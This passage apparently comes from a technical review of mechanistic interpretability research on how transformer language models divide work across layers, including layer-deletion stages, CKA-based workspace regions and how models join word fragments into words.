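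Swapping two middle layers also did less harm than deleting one. A toy example shows why this can happen. Let the residual stream be a single number, 10, and suppose that one layer adds 10% of what it receives and the next adds 1. The stream ends at 12 in the normal order, 12.1 if we swap the layers, and 11 if we delete the first. The swap changes the result less because both layers still contribute, though each receives a slightly different input. Lad and colleagues take the smaller harm from swapping as evidence that some of the layers' operations can run in either order, though they call for further experiments.

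Residual connections may explain much of the robustness. They let training build many short paths from input to output, so a model that loses one still has the others. GPT-2 may be more robust than Pythia because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

Removing the first layer may do damage because the remaining layers then get vectors unlike any they received in training, rather than because the first layer is a distinct stage of processing. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. The robustness of the middle layers is also uncertain, because averages over a million tokens of ordinary text can hide the effect of losing a layer that matters only for a rare task such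 as arithmetic.

### Four proposed stages

Deletion alone separates only the ends of a model from its middle. To divide the middle, Lad and colleagues added several other measurements, including the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens, the relative size of attention and MLP outputs, and the logit lens. They also counted prediction neurons, which raise the scores of particular tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower them. The result was a hypothesis of four stages:

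| Stage | Proposed work | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Deletion and swapping are catastrophic; attention is mostly local |
| Feature engineering | Builds features of words, entities and tasks from the context | Probes become more accurate and patching has more effect, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token; attention contributes heavily |
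| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into candidate next tokens | MLPs contribute more; prediction neurons appear; the logit lens moves towards the final prediction |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer needed and narrows the distribution | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; entropy falls |

The border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling lies about halfway through the model. Up to that point, the logit lens's distributions remain far from the final one, even though probes show that the vectors are gaining information about things like places and dates. The MLPs' output also grows during the last two stages, and it was largest near the end in all 16 models of the revised version, which include Llama and Qwen models.

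The revision contains a more direct test of the last stage. If late layers sharpen the prediction, running them twice should sharpen it further. Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of five layers and found that repeating a block in the second half of a model consistently lowered the entropy of its output. Benchmark scores also improved when the repeated block lay at 80–90% depth. These results fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit any process in which each late layer pushes the stream further towards the token that is already most likely.

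Lad and colleagues state that the borders between stages are approximate, that two stages may share a layer, and that a particular token may follow its own route. Their 2024 abstract called the stages "universal". The abstract of the 2025 NeurIPS conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, drops that word and renames the last stage "residual calibration".

### Comparing layers with CKA

Anthropic's account starts from the geometry of the layers instead. Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare vectors from different layers, because a layer may rotate its coordinates without changing what they encode. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing relations. Take the vectors for the same set of tokens at two layers, and subtract each layer's average vector. For each layer, stack the results as the rows of a matrix $V$ and compute the dot product of every pair of rows.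 This gives a table $K$ for each layer, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

$$K = VV^{\top}, \qquad \text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B \rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}$$

Here $\langle K_A, K_B \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and $\|K\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in table $K$.

Suppose layer A represents "cat" and "dog" as (1, 0) and "car" as (−2, 0), while layer B represents "cat" and "dog" as (0, 1) and "car" as (0, −2). Each word's two vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. But in both layers the animals are together and the car is the same distance from them, so the layers' tables of similarities between words are identical and CKA is 1. If a third layer had "cat" and "car" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (−2, 0), its CKA with layer A would be only 0.25.

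As a rough guide to CKA values on real models, *J-space, open models* (Elie, 2026) reports about 0.997 between two separate J-lens fits of the same model and 0.5 to 0.7 between different models at matching depths. Elie describes the work as "vibe coded", claims no expertise in the field, and let an AI agent run the experiments almost autonomously.

### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues computed CKA, a measure of similarity, between the J-lens vectors of every pair of layers in Sonnet 4.5. High values formed three blocks on a layer-by-layer grid. They call these the sensory region (up to about 38% depth), the workspace (from there to about 92%), and the motor region (the last few layers). Vectors at the first layer can encode little beyond the current token, and those at the last layer must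 encode the next one, so the researchers inferred that any shared store of intermediate concepts should be in the middle block.

Four other statistics change at similar depths. One is next-token accuracy, the share of positions at which the J-lens's top tokens include the model's prediction. It is near zero in most early layers, rises slightly at the start of the workspace, then climbs slowly until it jumps in the final few layers. Gurnee and colleagues treat the jump as marking the end of the workspace, since J-lens vectors beyond it mainly drive the next token.

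Excess kurtosis measures whether a set of scores has more extreme values than a bell curve:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

where $x$ is a score, $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a value of 0. If one token in a hundred scored 10 and the rest scored 0, the value would be 95. A readout made of noise should therefore stay near 0, while one that strongly favours a few tokens should score much higher. In Sonnet 4.5, excess kurtosis is near 0 for the first third of the layers, then rises, and falls again in the last few.

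The researchers also measured persistence, or how often the J-lens's top token at one position is still the top token a few positions later. They compared this with the same readouts in shuffled order. A theme such as arithmetic can stay relevant for a whole sentence, whereas the next token keeps changing. Persistence is close to the shuffled level in the early layers, rises sharply near 38% depth, peaks in the middle and falls back towards the shuffled level at the end.

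The last statistic is the effective dimensionality of the J-lens vectors, the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture most of their variation. This share is small in the early layers, so vectors for different tokens lie mostly within a small subspace. It rises steeply at about the same depth as the other measures, and rises again, less steeply, at the start of the motor region. Some change near the output is inevitable, because $J_l$ has to approach the identity matrix there and the J-lens vectors the rows of the unembedding, but how late and how suddenly this happens is informative.

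### Are the boundaries artefacts of the lens?

CKA and the four statistics all depend on the same matrices $J_l$, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. If the J-lens misses content in the early layers, as the R-lens results suggest, the sensory region may look emptier than it is.

To check the early boundary in another way, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 inputs that lay between two words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two countries:

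$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At every layer, they then measured how far the activation had moved along the line from the pure-B activation, $h_B$, to the pure-A activation, $h_A$:

$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

This share is 0 for a pure B and 1 for a pure A, and it is calculated without the J-lens. In the early layers it roughly followed the mixture, so a 40% blend gave a share of around 0.4. From about 38% depth onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at a threshold value of $\alpha$. The switch was about equally sharp in all later layers. For the most ambiguous blends, the middle and late layers settled on one country in some prompts and the other in others.

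This is the best evidence that something in the model itself changes near 38% depth, but it covers only country names, and real text never produces blended embeddings. It also doesn't rule out concepts in the early layers. When the input was an unblended country name, the J-lens began to show that country after only a few layers.

The test came from a theory of consciousness, which predicts that a stimulus enters the brain's "global workspace" either fully or not at all, an effect called ignition. In their commentary on the paper, two founders of the theory say that the result points toward ignition but that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

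The middle layers also stand out under other methods. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, used information theory rather than a lens and found a core of middle layers whose components carry information jointly, with more redundant layers on either side.

The late boundary has weaker support. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of it "somewhat post-hoc" and offer no principled definition separating workspace content from motor content. Predictions of the next token sometimes appear in the J-lens well before 92% depth.

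### Sharpness and other models

Both boundaries look sharper in the published results than they are. Gurnee and colleagues analysed 25 evenly spaced layers, so the measured layers are about 4% of the model's depth apart. A gradual change between 33% and 38% would therefore appear as a single step. They note that in some models the transitions are more gradual and the blocks contain smaller blocks.

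Neel Nanda and two collaborators repeated the CKA analysis on Qwen 3.6 27B and found similar but less clean squares on the grid. The workspace seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands, which made four or five bands in all. In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda accepts that models have a space for intermediate results but doubts that all its finer structural details carry over between models.

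Elie's informal study also shows three blocks in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, but it places the late boundary earlier. In six open models, the agent nudged the residual stream at one layer and measured what fraction of the immediate effect on the output reached the next token. The fraction dropped at about 60–70% depth in every model, which the study treats as the end of the middle band. If that is right, the motor region takes up a third or more of these models, compared with less than a tenth of Sonnet 4.5. An error by the agent or a difference in method could also explain the gap.

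The same study gives some reason to doubt that the middle layers have an especially lasting influence. On 128-token sequences, the effect of a nudge in the middle band was almost as strong 96 tokens later as it was 12 tokens later. But when the agent repeated the test on 4,096-token sequences in two models, the effect faded at every layer, most slowly in the early layers and fastest in the late ones. This does not contradict Anthropic's persistence statistic, which tracks what the J-lens shows at successive positions, not how long one position affects the output.

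### Lining up the stages and the regions

Put side by side, the two accounts look like this. The depths are approximate, especially for the four stages:

| Depth | Lad and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First few layers | Detokenization | Sensory |
| Up to 38% | Feature engineering | Sensory |
| 38–50% | Feature engineering | Workspace |
| 50–92% | Prediction ensembling | Workspace |
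| Last few layers | Residual sharpening | Motor |

The accounts match best at the end of the model, although Lad and colleagues emphasise the removal of leftover features there, while Gurnee and colleagues emphasise the representation of the next token. Each layer of the smallest GPT-2 model is 8% of its depth, so the whole motor region would be a single layer in that model.

The two divisions match less well in the early layers. Detokenization should take only a few layers, while the sensory region covers more than a third of the model. Much of feature engineering therefore takes place in the sensory region, where the J-lens shows little or nothing. Both observations can be correct, because a probe can detect features that do not correspond to any word the model might output.

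The evidence conflicts most clearly at the halfway point, where Lad and colleagues place a major transition but the CKA grid for Sonnet 4.5 shows one long block from 38% to 92% depth. Different methods may explain part of this conflict. Lad and colleagues measured progress towards the prediction with the logit lens, which in Sonnet 4.5 begins to agree with the J-lens only at about 62% depth. The midpoint transition may therefore be where the content moves into the output's coordinates, without the content itself changing suddenly. A border at the midpoint would also be consistent with the bands that Nanda saw inside the workspace.

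Wes Gurnee worked on both accounts, so they are not fully independent. They also cover very different models. The deletion experiments used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, all far weaker than Sonnet 4.5.

### One running guess or specialised parts

A rival view, called iterative inference, doesn't divide processing into stages. It holds that the residual stream carries a running guess about the next token, which every layer adjusts to reduce the model's prediction error. Deleting a layer would then remove only one small adjustment, and neighbouring layers could be swapped, much as Lad and colleagues observed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also treats robustness to deletion as evidence that adjacent layers hold similar representations.

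The opposing view is that individual attention heads and neurons have specific jobs and combine into circuits. A head that uses another component's result must come after it, so order should matter. Researchers have found many such components, but this does not show that most of the network works this way.

Lad and colleagues tried to determine whether layers do overlapping or distinct work by examining what swapped layers write to the stream. Suppose layer 11 runs in layer 10's place. If it now writes roughly what layer 10 would have written there, the two layers do overlapping work, as iterative inference predicts. If it still writes what it wrote in its original position, and this has little in common with its neighbours' output, it does distinct work. They measured both kinds of overlap by cosine similarity in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B.

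The effect of moving an MLP depended on its depth. During feature engineering, an MLP that moved one place earlier produced an output closer to that of the MLP it replaced than to its own usual output. In the second half of the model, an MLP's output stayed much the same wherever it ran, and was nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs. The MLPs therefore looked interchangeable in the first half and specialised in the second. Attention varied by model, with the heads' outputs becoming more alike in the second half of GPT-2 XL but less alike in the second half of Pythia 1.4B.

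Evidence from lenses is also inconclusive. The logit lens shows almost no movement towards the final prediction in the first half of a model, which seems to rule out a running guess that improves at every layer. A defender of iterative inference can reply that early layers represent the guess in different coordinates, since the tuned lens finds better predictions there. But in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, that advantage came from the tuned lens's constant bias, which doesn't depend on the text, so it is poor evidence of a guess about that text. Iterative inference is more convincing as a description of how neighbouring layers share work than as a claim that all layers do the same work.

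### From grammar to meaning

Tenney and colleagues claimed that BERT works as a pipeline that processes grammar before meaning. Critics distrusted the probes behind this claim, so Liu and colleagues tested the order using magnets, which are tokens whose direction predicts the lengths of the other vectors in a text. A magnet is stronger when its predictions are better. It is repelling if vectors that point in its direction tend to be short, and attracting if they tend to be long. Liu and colleagues looked for magnets in 100 paragraphs, using BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the early layers, repelling magnets were overwhelmingly function words such as "the". The correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether it was a function word or a content word reached 0.8, then declined with depth. In the middle layers, many magnets switched between repelling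 and attracting.

The ablations in BERT followed the same order. Removing the early repelling magnets ruined part-of-speech tagging but not sentiment classification, and removing the late attracting magnets did the reverse. However, the early magnets were mostly function words, while the late ones in the sentiment task were mostly words that expressed the sentiment. The two ablations therefore differed in the kind of word they removed as well as in depth, and a sentiment classifier might do well without function words such as "the" at any layer.

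Informal probing experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, also found a rough order. In very short texts, classifiers recovered properties of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible, best from layers 2 to 7. They recovered relations between two objects best from layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies, such as "seed is to tree as egg is to chicken", best from layers 10 to 15.

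The progression was less simple in larger models. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, accuracy on relations and analogies peaked at layers 12 to 16 (roughly 15–20% depth), dipped, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33 (roughly 31–41%). Qwen 2.5 72B showed the same double peak, but DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, did not. The second peak may come from the use of wider context, because it overlaps with the layers that best preserved the same information after about 100 words of filler. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. If these models resemble Sonnet 4.5, classifiers can recover fairly abstract relations from layers where the J-lens shows almost nothing.

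## Joining word fragments into words

A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by counting which strings occur often, so its fragments need not mean anything. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and uses two tokens for "Hawaii" but four for "hawaii". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives these examples and notes that the meaning of "patrolling" does not follow from "pat" and "rolling". A model has to learn what such combinations mean and recover the meaning each time one appears. This recovery is called detokenization, and it is the first of Lad and colleagues' four stages.

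Tokenizers tend to split text into more fragments in languages other than English. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, ran the tokenizer of a Qwen3 model on the same texts in 111 languages. For a similar number of characters, Odia, a language of eastern India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English, and Hindi more than four times as many.

Because of the causal mask, the model can combine all the fragments of "northeastern" only at the last one, "astern", so researchers look for the joined word there.

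### The word at its last fragment

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether Llama 2-7B distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the fragments, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. At each layer, they classified the vector at the last fragment as word or nonword by its nearest labelled neighbours. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last fragment, so the classifier was not just detecting fragments that often occur together.

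They then tested whether the vector identifies the specific word. They split words that are normally a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and searched the model's input embeddings for the one closest to the vector at the last fragment. At layer 15, the closest embedding belonged to the original word more than 80% of the time. This fell to about 40% when the words had typing errors instead of clean splits.

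Words that always take several tokens have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, inserting the last fragment's vector into a prompt where the model has to repeat a word. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked best, and the model repeated 64% of the words correctly. About 23% of the words failed at every layer. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon" that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but doesn't include every word. A failure could also mean that the model represents the word in a form this prompt can't reveal.

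The vectors also work as ordinary tokens. Kaplan and colleagues mapped them into new vocabulary entries and trained only a small correction to those entries. With these entries, the model's next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 51.9%, compared with 52.2% without them. The new entries shortened the input by 10.5% to 14.5% across three datasets.

Feucht and colleagues found a different sign of joining. They trained linear probes on Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to name the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream at one position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on both the current and the preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. The same happened at the last fragment of multi-token words, but not at other positions. They call this effect token erasure, and they turned it into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position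 $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \left[\,w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\right]}{2n+1}$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is how much the probe's probability for the correct token at position $t+i$ falls between layer 1 and layer 9, when the probe reads position $t$. The weight $w$ is 1 if that token lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before the start. For example, Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If the probabilities for all three tokens each fall by 0.8 at "ary", and none fall at the other two positions, the full word scores 2.4/7, or 0.34. The partial sequence "gary" scores 0.8/5, or 0.16, because the fall for "Cal" is subtracted.

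The score detects words poorly. On 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered under 2% of the multi-token words for Llama 2-7B, and fewer than half of the sequences it picked out were words or names. "Erasure" may also be too strong a term. Kaplan and colleagues could get the same model to reproduce a word's fragments from vectors at layers 5 to 7, in the range where the probes fail to identify them. The vectors therefore still contain this information for many words, but in a form that a linear probe for individual tokens cannot decode.

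### Canonicity

These results show where a joined word appears but not which components produce it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) changed activations in Llama 2-7B to trace the process. They number layers from zero, so their Layer 1 is the second of the model's 32 layers and their Layer 30 is the 31st.

They needed a correct answer to compare with, so they used 8,933 English words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially. Each word runs through the model once as a single token and once in two fragments. Canonicity is the cosine similarity between the two residual streams after Layer 30, measured at the word's last token:

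$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h_{30}^{\text{split}},\; h_{30}^{\text{whole}}\right)$$

Similarity at layer 30 tracked how closely the model's next-token predictions agreed for the split and the whole word better than similarity at any other layer. The two inputs led to the same top prediction 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

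A split that keeps the stem whole can apparently be harder to join than one that makes no grammatical sense. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts much the same continuations as after the whole word "advanced", such as "technology", with a KL divergence of only 0.05. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet", so it seems to treat the final "d" as the start of a new word. "Show" + "n" fails similarly, leading to "nights", while "sh" + "own" succeeds.

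Canonicity applies only to words that have a single-token version, which excludes the rare words, technical terms and names that tokenizers actually split. A model might also represent a word usefully in a way that differs from its single-token form, and this would fail the canonicity test.

### Separating attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that share a fragment, where one split succeeds and the other fails. Which fragment they share determines which component could cause the difference.

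If two words share their last fragment, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", the model's runs on them start with the same vector at "or". The runs can differ there only because attention brings in information from the first fragment. If the words share their first fragment, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", attention can copy the same information from it in both runs, so the difference has to come from how the model processes the last fragment, mainly in the MLP.

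This second argument has a gap, because a different last fragment produces a different query and could draw different amounts from "fo". Busigin and Pinter checked this by comparing the outputs of Layer 1 attention at the last fragment. The cosine similarity of the outputs averaged 0.95 in pairs with the same first fragment and 0.74 in pairs with different first fragments.

They next copied one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one. With Layer 1 attention copied from "po" + "or", for example, the run on "err" + "or" ends up closer to "poor" than to "error". The measure is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

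$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each $c$ is the similarity to the successful run's whole word, here "poor". In one set of measurements, $c$ averaged 0.44 in the failed run, 0.69 after the patch and 0.91 in the successful run, so the patch closed 0.25 of the 0.47 gap, or 53%.

| | Shared last fragment | Shared first fragment |
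|---|---|---|
| Successful split (canonicity) | po + or (0.91) | fo + lder (0.94) |
| Failed split (canonicity) | err + or (0.48) | fo + od (0.51) |
| Gap closed by Layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
| Gap closed by Layer 1 MLP | 28% at most | 53% |

Attention matters when the first fragment differs, and the MLP matters when the last fragment differs. Busigin and Pinter infer that attention carries a signal from the earlier fragment to the last one, and that the MLP then combines this signal with the last fragment's own vector.

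Two controls support this reading. The attention patch raised the model's agreement with the whole word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, while a patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%. The attention patch also closed much more of the gap for split words (50.8%) than for word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" (6.2%), which the model doesn't need to fuse. Busigin and Pinter adapted the gap measure for this comparison because a pair of words has no single-token form.

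Neither patch closes the whole gap, however, so Layer 1 is the largest contributor but not the only one. When the last fragment is shared, the MLPs' contribution peaks at Layer 2 and then fades gradually.

### The heads that gather fragments

Most of the attention effect in Llama 2-7B comes from three heads in Layer 1. Copying head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects, so the heads work jointly. The signal lies in the value vectors they copy, since patching the queries, keys or attention weights changed almost nothing. Their output is only slightly aligned with the whole word's embedding (mean cosine similarity 0.053), so the MLP isn't just passing along a word that attention has already assembled.

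Lad and colleagues had already looked for such heads, which they call subjoiner heads. They compared sequences of 16 tokens whose last four form a word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences whose last tokens do not. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 moved information from earlier fragments to the last one and gave most weight to the word's first fragment. The other sequences showed no such pattern. Kaplan and colleagues found a corresponding trend in Llama 2-7B's average attention weights. At the second fragment of a two-token word, attention to the first fragment was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. At whole words, attention to the preceding token was lower at first and higher later.

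Lad and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers put most of their weight on nearby tokens and that this preference weakens with depth. To test what the layers do with this local information, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut a long text down to its last few tokens and compared the final token's vector before and after the cut, after subtracting the average vector. With five tokens left, the two vectors were very similar in the first layers and grew less alike over about ten layers. They were never identical, so some long-range information arrives early. With ten tokens left, the cut affected word fragments the least after the first layer, while punctuation and common words such as "the" changed more. The team suggests that the model has to join fragments before wider context is much use.

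Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found the same preferences without running the model on any text. In GPT-2's first layer, the input at each position is a token embedding $e$ plus a position vector $p$. The score that a head gives to an earlier position $j$ from the current position $i$ therefore splits into six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W p_j^{\top} + p_i W e_j^{\top} + e_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^{\top} + b\,p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

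$W$ combines the head's query and key weights, $b$ comes from the query's bias, and the $\sigma$ terms come from normalization. The first term depends only on which two tokens are involved. When the current token is "iens", head 7 scores "sap" highest in the whole vocabulary and "Al" second highest, which would make "sapiens" and "Aliens". The two terms that contain only position vectors and the bias favour nearby positions. Together, these terms direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word. Whole words need no joining, but Kamoda and colleagues do not explain what turns off the preference for nearby tokens when the current token is a whole word.

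### Does the first layer depend only on the current token?

Attention can read earlier positions in every layer, including the first, so the first layer's output can depend on earlier tokens. Lad and colleagues nevertheless write that the first layer is only a function of the current token, which is one reason they treat it as an extension of the embedding. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, make the same claim about Pythia's first layer because its attention and MLP run in parallel. This is true of the MLP, but the layer's attention can still write information from earlier tokens into the residual stream. In GPT-2 the MLP comes after attention, so even the first MLP can receive that information.

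Trained models use information from other tokens as early as the first layer. The weights of head 7 in GPT-2's first layer favour the other half of a word. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the vectors just after the first layer matched the originals much better with five tokens of context than with the current token alone, so the preceding tokens must have had some influence.

Llama 2-7B matches Lad and colleagues' description more closely. Copying any Layer 0 component at the last fragment between inputs with different first fragments did not affect whether the model joined the fragments into a word. The first layer therefore seems to bring in nothing from other positions for this task. But zeroing the Layer 0 MLP at the last fragment did about as much damage as zeroing the Layer 1 MLP, which fits the idea that Layer 0 acts as an extended embedding.

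### Lookup or composition

Researchers also disagree about what the MLP does with the fragments. Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving the whole word from memory. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that most resembled the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could identify from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs made little difference.

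This test is partly circular, because it removes whatever resembles the word and then checks for the resemblance. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, in which they split country names into fragments and had the model name each country's capital. Removing the matching outputs reduced accuracy from 88% to 41%, while removing random outputs reduced it to 74%. The model therefore needs the matching outputs to use the name, not just to make it recognisable.

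Busigin and Pinter conclude that the Layer 1 MLP composes the word continuously instead of retrieving a stored entry. They multiplied the MLP's output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined, with no threshold or step.

However, scaling the MLP's output does not test how the MLP computed it. Suppose the stream contains (1, 0), the whole word is (1, 1), and the MLP has looked up the missing part, (0, 1), in a table. If we add $\alpha$ times this vector to the stream, the cosine similarity with the word is 0.71 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.95 at 0.5, 1 at 1 and 0.95 at 2. The curve is smooth even though the vector came from a discrete lookup. The experiment does show that the later layers respond gradually to the strength of the signal. A test for lookup would have to change the MLP's input by small amounts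 and check whether its output jumps.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that models store words in a table with one entry per word. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to one of 21 compounds, such as "social security", but not to either of its words in other combinations. They found many such neurons, but each also fired on a large number of unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of them in one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. A model that combines neurons this way can recognise far more phrases than it has neurons, because only one phrase can end at a given token.

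Google DeepMind's team studied the same question with athletes' names. If an MLP's output for a name were the sum of separate contributions from the first name and surname, its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would add up to the same total as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". The early MLPs went 60% to 70% of the way to breaking this equality, compared with 20% to 40% for MLPs with random weights. Training therefore makes their outputs depend more on the specific combination of names. Later MLPs also used the outputs of earlier ones, which rules out the simplest version of lookup, where each neuron recognises a name directly from its tokens.

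The two accounts differ less than the words "lexicon" and "composition" suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and that more than one layer may store it. Busigin and Pinter's composition must also rely on memory, since no general rule leads from "pat" and "rolling" to "patrolling". A smooth function whose weights have memorised many particular combinations would fit both sets of results.

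### Longer words

Busigin and Pinter also split words into up to six fragments. They copied the entire residual stream at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where this closed 80% of the gap. When the first fragment differed, two-fragment words reached 80% at Layer 2 and six-fragment words at Layer 6. Going from two to three fragments added about three layers, and each further fragment added less than one.

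These depths mark the point where the stream contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish processing the word. The word can become readable later, so these depths are compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' later peaks at layers 5 to 7 and at layer 15.

The middle fragments help carry the signal. Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at these positions in a successful run with those from the failed run. The middle fragments were the same in both runs, so any damage had to come from information that their positions had picked up from the first fragment. Canonicity fell by up to 9% for three-fragment words and 21% for five-fragment words. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it.

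Mehta and colleagues observed something similar when they decoded the vectors with Patchscopes. For "Layla", split into "L", "ay" and "la", they could read "Lay" at the second fragment in the first layer and the full name at the third fragment in the fifth layer. They found such partial words in several languages, including English and Gujarati. The relays plausibly pass on partial words, but the relay experiment shows only that some information gets through.

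### Twelve models and three position encodings

Busigin and Pinter found the same division between attention and the MLP in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families and had 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers needed to join the fragments varied with how each model encodes position. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so how well they match reflects the distance between tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows with distance. Learned absolute positions are trained vectors, which GPT-2, for example, adds to its input.

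| Position encoding | Models | 80% layer, two fragments | 80% layer, four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama 2, Gemma 2, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models, two OPT models | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter give a range of 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. Size, depth, tokenizer and training data did not separate the two groups. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but GPT-J reached 80% at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary head can pick out the previous token at once, while a model with learned positions must first compute which position is the previous one. They have not tested this, and nobody has trained models that differ only in their position encoding.

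The explanation must also fit Kamoda and colleagues' finding that attention in the smallest GPT-2 already favours nearby, related tokens in the first layer. In the two larger GPT-2 models, however, copying the whole stream after Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Attending to the right fragment is evidently not enough to produce the joined word, and the slow step in these models may come afterwards.

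### Predicting failed joins

If the early layers decide whether a word comes together, their activations should reveal the outcome. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and subtracted one group's average vector from the other's:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

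The probe scored new splits by how far their vectors point along $\hat{d}$. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful split scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with 0.5 for guessing. After Layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

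The probe would score lower on an unselected set of splits, because the test left out the middle 60%. Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a probe to flag badly joined words before a model finishes its answer. The probe would then have to work on words that the tokenizer normally splits, which have no single-token version to check its results against.

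## Settling which sense a word has

"Bank" is usually a single token with one embedding for all its senses, so a model must use context to tell them apart. Context changes the vector for such a word within the first few layers, but the senses are usually easiest to distinguish somewhat deeper. How much deeper depends on the model and on how the separation is measured.

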